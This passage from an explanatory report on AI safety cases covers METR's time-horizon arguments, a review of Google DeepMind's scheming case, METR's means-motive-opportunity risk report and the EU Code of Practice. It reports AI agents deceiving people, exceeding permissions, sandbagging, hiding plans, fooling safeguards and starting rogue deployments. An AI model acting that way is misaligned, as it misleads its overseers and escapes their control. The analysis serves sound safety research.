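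METR believed that most reasonable extrapolations of the trend would stay below 20 hours, and that agents at that level would still be too unreliable to pose either danger. Agents also tend to do worse in real work than on software benchmarks. Some could solve hour-long programming problems but made disastrous mistakes when stocking a vending machine. METR therefore treated its benchmark figures as rough upper limits on what agents could do in practice.

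Several checks barely changed the result. The horizon rose to 3 hours and 50 minutes when METR counted cheating as success, and was 3 hours and 28 minutes when it left out seven faulty tasks. But for the later GPT-5.6 Sol, the estimate ranged from 11 hours to more than 270 hours depending on how METR treated cheating. The same kind of argument can therefore hold for one model and fail for its successor because the successor behaves differently.

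The argument also depended on OpenAI's assurances to METR that it had not artificially suppressed the model's abilities, had not directly trained it to hide misaligned reasoning, and had shared any known methods that would drastically improve its performance. METR assumed these statements were true without verifying them. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the published account. METR did not assess the model's alignment or the risk of misuse, so its conclusion does not cover how the model would behave.

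The worst case held, but only narrowly. In March 2026 METR measured Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, though the comparison is rough because the model came from another company and METR had since enlarged its set of tasks. By November public models had reached 27 hours. METR had treated 20 hours as a level that was still safe, not as the point where danger begins, so a 27-hour model isn't necessarily dangerous. But a developer could no longer use the 20-hour argument to show that it is safe.

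### Google DeepMind's scheming case

In 2025 Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind published a safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. It concerned scheming, in which a model secretly pursues aims that its developers didn't intend. Barrett, Campos Zabala and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, describe its two main claims:

- To cause severe harm while in use inside the company, a misaligned model would need both the stealth of the most skilled humans and a basic awareness of its own situation.
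- Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks at least one of these, according to tests of each.

The logic is sound, because a model that lacks even one of the abilities needed to cause the harm can't cause it. The reviewers therefore looked for weaknesses in the claims themselves.

They argue that severe harm doesn't require exceptional stealth. In two past incidents, one bad change passed through ordinary controls. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the United Kingdom alone. In 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital lost over $460 million after installing faulty code that sent more than 4 million orders to the market in 45 minutes.

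The CrowdStrike example is the better of the two because Knight Capital's losses were too small to count as severe harm. DeepMind had not defined the term, so Barrett and colleagues used their own definition, which requires losses above $1 billion, at least 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. Both events were accidents, so they don't show how easily someone could cause such damage on purpose. Still, a model with access to the right system might have to get only one change past its reviewers, which is much less than the safety case assumes.

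The reviewers found that the tests moderately support narrow claims about how Gemini behaved on DeepMind's tasks, but only weakly support the broader claim that the model lacks these abilities in real use. One reason is that DeepMind had no proof that the model wasn't sandbagging. No current method could provide that proof, but fine-tuning and other checks can make sandbagging less likely, and a safety case can report them.

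Barrett and colleagues also couldn't tell exactly what the case covered. The "model" might be the network alone or the network with tools and long-term memory. "Internal deployment" might mean a research team or all of Google's roughly 185,000 employees. The case didn't specify when it would expire, even though developers are trying to improve some of the abilities it lists as missing. One of these is a model's understanding of its own situation, which makes it a more useful assistant.

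The review has limits too. Six people spent about four person-months on it and had little contact with Google DeepMind. They didn't know whether the company had used the case to decide on a release or had written it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for release decisions. Some of the missing material may exist inside the company. The reviewers praised the case for being unusually explicit, which let outsiders find the premise about stealth and look for counterexamples.

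### Means, motive and opportunity

METR took a broader approach in its first *Frontier Risk Report*, published in May 2026. Its researchers had access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, and to private information about how the companies used them. The researchers asked what agents could do, whether agents would attempt harmful actions, and whether such attempts could succeed despite the safeguards. In a commentary on the report, Wiblin calls these means, motive and opportunity.

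METR's *Progress Report* (2026) summarises the findings:

- **Means.** Where it is cheap to check progress, agents complete software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They are much weaker at stealth, strategic judgement and anticipating an opponent.
- **Motive.** Agents that face hard tasks routinely deceive people or exceed their permissions in order to finish, or to appear to finish. Outside artificial scenarios, METR knew of no case in which an agent took extreme action to gain long-term power.
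- **Opportunity.** The companies' safeguards caught many harmful actions, but they varied in quality, and a METR researcher working inside Anthropic could disable or fool some of them with modest effort.

METR concluded that agents plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. The agents could not have hidden a large one from an active investigation or kept it running against a determined effort to shut it down. METR expected more robust rogue deployments to become much more plausible within months.

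Separating the questions allowed METR to use different evidence for each. It used benchmarks and open-ended challenges to assess means. To assess motive, it relied heavily on real incidents and gave little weight to benchmarks of propensity or staged demonstrations of misalignment, which is sensible because models often recognise staged tests. METR could show from these incidents that agents overreach on hard tasks, but it couldn't calculate how often, because nobody knows how many sessions passed without an incident.

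The three questions don't cover whether a developer could make agents overreach less. Good safeguards might stop an agent that keeps trying to break out, but if a company relies on them alone and they fail, the agent still has the habit. A change in training might remove the habit, even in an agent that nobody is watching.

The attack on Hugging Face two months later fits the finding about motive, since the agents were trying to score well on tasks that many of them couldn't solve. METR's report had correctly described the general tendency, but it hadn't predicted that hundreds of agents would act on it together.

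### A coding agent used a million times a year

In a hypothetical example, a company wants to release a coding agent that customers will use a million times a year. It fears that the agent might carry out a complex attack on the company's own network, or make a serious mistake in ordinary work, such as deleting a customer's database. The company will accept at most 50 serious mistakes a year.

To support the behaviour claim, the company runs 30,000 trials that closely resemble real use and sees no serious mistakes. By the 3/n rule, the rate of serious mistakes could still be as high as 1 in 10,000, or 100 a year. Forecasts from tests are often wrong by a factor of up to five, so the company allows for 500 a year. That margin may be too small. OpenAI's forecast for calculator hacking was off by a factor of 21, and an error that large would mean 2,100 serious mistakes a year.

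The company's steerability claim is that training the agent to ask for confirmation before it deletes anything prevents 90% of serious mistakes. If so, at most 50 a year remain and the agent meets the target. If the training prevents only 80%, up to 100 could remain.

The tests can't show which figure is right. The company found no serious mistakes in 30,000 trials before the training, so it can't find fewer afterwards. Even if the original rate had been 1 in 10,000, it would expect three mistakes in 30,000 trials before the training and 0.3 after it, too few to measure the percentage reduction. To meet the target from trials alone, with the same fivefold margin, the company would need an upper limit of 10 serious mistakes a year. That would take 300,000 trials without a serious mistake, ten times as many as it ran before the training.

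The company could instead provoke mistakes, perhaps with misleading file names, and might find that the training cuts them from 200 in 1,000 trials to 20. Developers have measured reductions of this size for behaviour that was common enough to count. Feakins and colleagues cite work by OpenAI and Apollo Research that cut the risk of scheming from over 10% to under 1%. But the company in the invented case has to assume that the training works as well on natural mistakes as on provoked ones. That assumption belongs in the safety case as a side-claim, and it may be the weakest part.

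*The inability claim.* Security experts estimate that the attack on the company's network would take a skilled person 100 hours. The agent's 50% time horizon is 27 hours, and the company's argument applies only while the horizon stays below 100. If horizons double every 3.6 months, successors will pass that limit after

3.6 × log₂(100/27) ≈ 6.8 months

METR considers it quite possible that the measured horizon is too low by a factor of two, in which case the limit is 3.2 months away. If the company keeps replacing the model, a safety case that it reviews once a year would then expire before its first review.

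A worse problem with this claim is that an agent with a 50% horizon of 27 hours can still complete some longer tasks. With METR's formula and the slope from the earlier example, β = 0.6, it would complete about 31% of 100-hour tasks. An attacker, or an agent that gets several chances, may need only one success. By the same formula, the success rate on 100-hour tasks would fall below 5% only if the horizon were less than about 45 minutes. The formula may be inaccurate this far from the middle of the curve. A company that wants to claim inability should measure how often the agent succeeds at tasks that resemble the attack, rather than rely on the 50% horizon.

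### Findings that would void each claim

A safety case is easier to trust if its writers say in advance what would prove them wrong. For the coding agent, their list might look like this.

| Claim | Evidence | Finding that would void it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent can't carry out the attack | Failure on similar tasks with strong elicitation | One success with better prompts or tools, evidence of sandbagging, or a successor with a horizon of 100 hours |
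| Without the new training, there are at most 500 serious mistakes a year | 30,000 clean trials and a fivefold margin | A higher rate in real use, or evidence that the agent recognised the trials and acted differently |
| The training prevents 90% of them | A 90% fall in provoked mistakes | A smaller fall in natural mistakes, or an ordinary request that makes the agent skip the confirmation |

These findings are only useful if someone looks for them after release. At 50 serious mistakes a year, the company should see about four a month. If mistakes occur independently, it would see ten or more in only about 1% of months, so ten in one month would be a strong reason to reopen the case.

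The company couldn't tell from the count alone which claim was false. Ten mistakes a month is 120 a year, which could be what remains after the training prevents only 76% of 500 mistakes, or 90% of 1,200. In the first case the company should improve the training, and in the second it should also find out why its trials were so unrepresentative. To find out which is true, it could replay a large sample of real sessions in a sandbox, with and without the training.

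Clymer and colleagues want independent auditors to check continuously whether a safety case still holds, and regulators to withdraw approval immediately if new evidence invalidates the case. This could happen if users find new jailbreaks, for example, or if a model that keeps learning acquires new knowledge.

### When separate claims interact

One objection to this approach is that accidents often come from combinations of factors. A safety case might make sound separate claims about capability, behaviour and safeguards, and still miss a danger that arises from how the three interact.

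A safety case can greatly underestimate risk if it wrongly assumes that safeguards fail independently. Suppose refusal training stops 98% of harmful requests and a filter stops 99% when tested separately. If the two fail independently, 2 in 10,000 harmful requests get through. But wording that gets a request past the model's refusals may also get it past the filter. If half of the requests that get past the refusals also get past the filter, 100 in 10,000 get through, 50 times as many.

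Trying to change a model's behaviour can also make the evidence about that behaviour less reliable. For example, penalising a model for detected cheating can teach it to hide its plans. Agents working in groups can also interact in ways that tests of a single agent miss, as in the attack on Hugging Face.

Existing methods partly address how risks combine. Clymer and colleagues propose assessing each part of a system separately and then, in a final step, assessing harms that arise from interactions between the parts. Goemans and colleagues include a side-claim that individually acceptable risks do not add up to an unacceptable total. In practice, developers may not do this work. Barrett and colleagues point out that Google DeepMind's safety framework assesses misuse, automated AI research and misalignment as separate risks, but not combinations of them, such as a person misusing a model that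 is also scheming.

The objection is a good reason to add claims about interactions and test them on the finished system, with its tools and safeguards in place, but not to merge the measurements. An overall test of the coding agent would include some interactions, but its developer would still need 300,000 trials without a failure to support the target directly. If the agent failed, the result wouldn't show whether to limit its tools, change its training or replace the filter.

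### Criticism from safety engineers

Feakins and colleagues, who work in safety engineering and law at the University of York, think AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" without enough of the method. In their view, developers typically use an AI safety case to justify releasing a finished model, essentially arguing that it is safe because testers found nothing seriously wrong. An aircraft engine is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its design, and bird-strike tests are only one part of the argument for its safety.

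They recommend identifying hazards, meaning possible sources of harm, before development starts. The developer then removes the hazards it can, reduces the others, and records what risk remains and who has accepted it. They also object to separate safety cases for stages such as pretraining, because decisions at one stage affect the others. They warn that focusing on catastrophes, such as thousands of deaths, leaves out harms like the psychological effects of sycophancy.

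Developers can't remove all knowledge of chemical and biological weapons from the pretraining data, for example, so they train the model on human feedback to refuse dangerous requests. This works imperfectly, so they add another method to reduce the remaining risk. The person responsible may then accept that the human feedback has made the model more sycophantic, a side effect that a safety case about weapons alone would not cover.

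The GPT-4o update supports much of this criticism, since its sycophancy came from earlier decisions about rewards. A list of hazards with a test for each might have caught the problem before release.

The comparison with aircraft is limited because engineers understand why a stronger blade survives a bird strike, whereas AI developers often can't predict what a change in training will do, so they depend more on tests of the finished model. Feakins and colleagues themselves expect many quantitative methods from engineering to work poorly on such uncertain systems. Not all the AI templates stop at release; Goemans and colleagues require plans for revising the case and withdrawing the model.

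Feakins and colleagues also criticise a proposal by Clymer and colleagues that outside experts should write a "risk case", arguing that the system is dangerous, for regulators to read alongside the safety case. They say that authorities such as the British Ministry of Defence have considered risk cases and rejected them. Yet Barrett and colleagues did something similar when they wrote three counter-cases against Google DeepMind's argument, and found that this helped expose weak assumptions. A developer that wants to launch a product also has little incentive to search hard for reasons not to.

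### Capabilities and propensities in the EU code

The safety and security chapter of the European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) applies to the most advanced models. Under this chapter, companies that sign the code agree to send regulators a report that resembles a safety case. The report must explain in detail why the model's risks are acceptable and describe the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold.

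The code is voluntary, and following it doesn't conclusively prove that a company complies with the EU's AI Act. But the EU's AI Office gained the power to enforce the Act's rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

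The code lists 14 capabilities that may be sources of risk, such as offensive hacking and evading human oversight. It separately lists 10 propensities, such as a tendency to use capabilities in harmful ways. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes that companies must look beyond capabilities when they identify risks. They must also keep gathering information about both capabilities and propensities after release.

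Capabilities count for more than propensities when a company decides whether a risk is acceptable. Companies normally sort each risk into tiers, which they must define by capabilities and may also define by propensities. This resembles the rule of thumb from Shevlane and colleagues that a dangerous capability is reason enough for precautions.

The code has no separate heading for steerability but covers it in several places. It defines loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model. It counts harmful resistance to changes in a model's goals as a propensity, and lists how easily attackers can remove a model's guardrails among other sources of risk. Companies must test whether their safeguards work as planned, including against jailbreaks and hostile retraining, and consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken.

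They must also leave a safety margin that accounts for later gains in capability, testers failing to bring out a model's full abilities, attackers getting around safeguards, and the past accuracy of similar assessments. The fivefold allowance for the coding agent is a margin of the last kind.

A company could follow the rule on tiers and still treat very different models alike. In the earlier example of three programming models, B and C differed only in how well an instruction stopped them from cheating. If the company defined its tiers by capability alone, B and C would be in the same tier, and regulators would see the difference only in the company's evidence about behaviour and safeguards.
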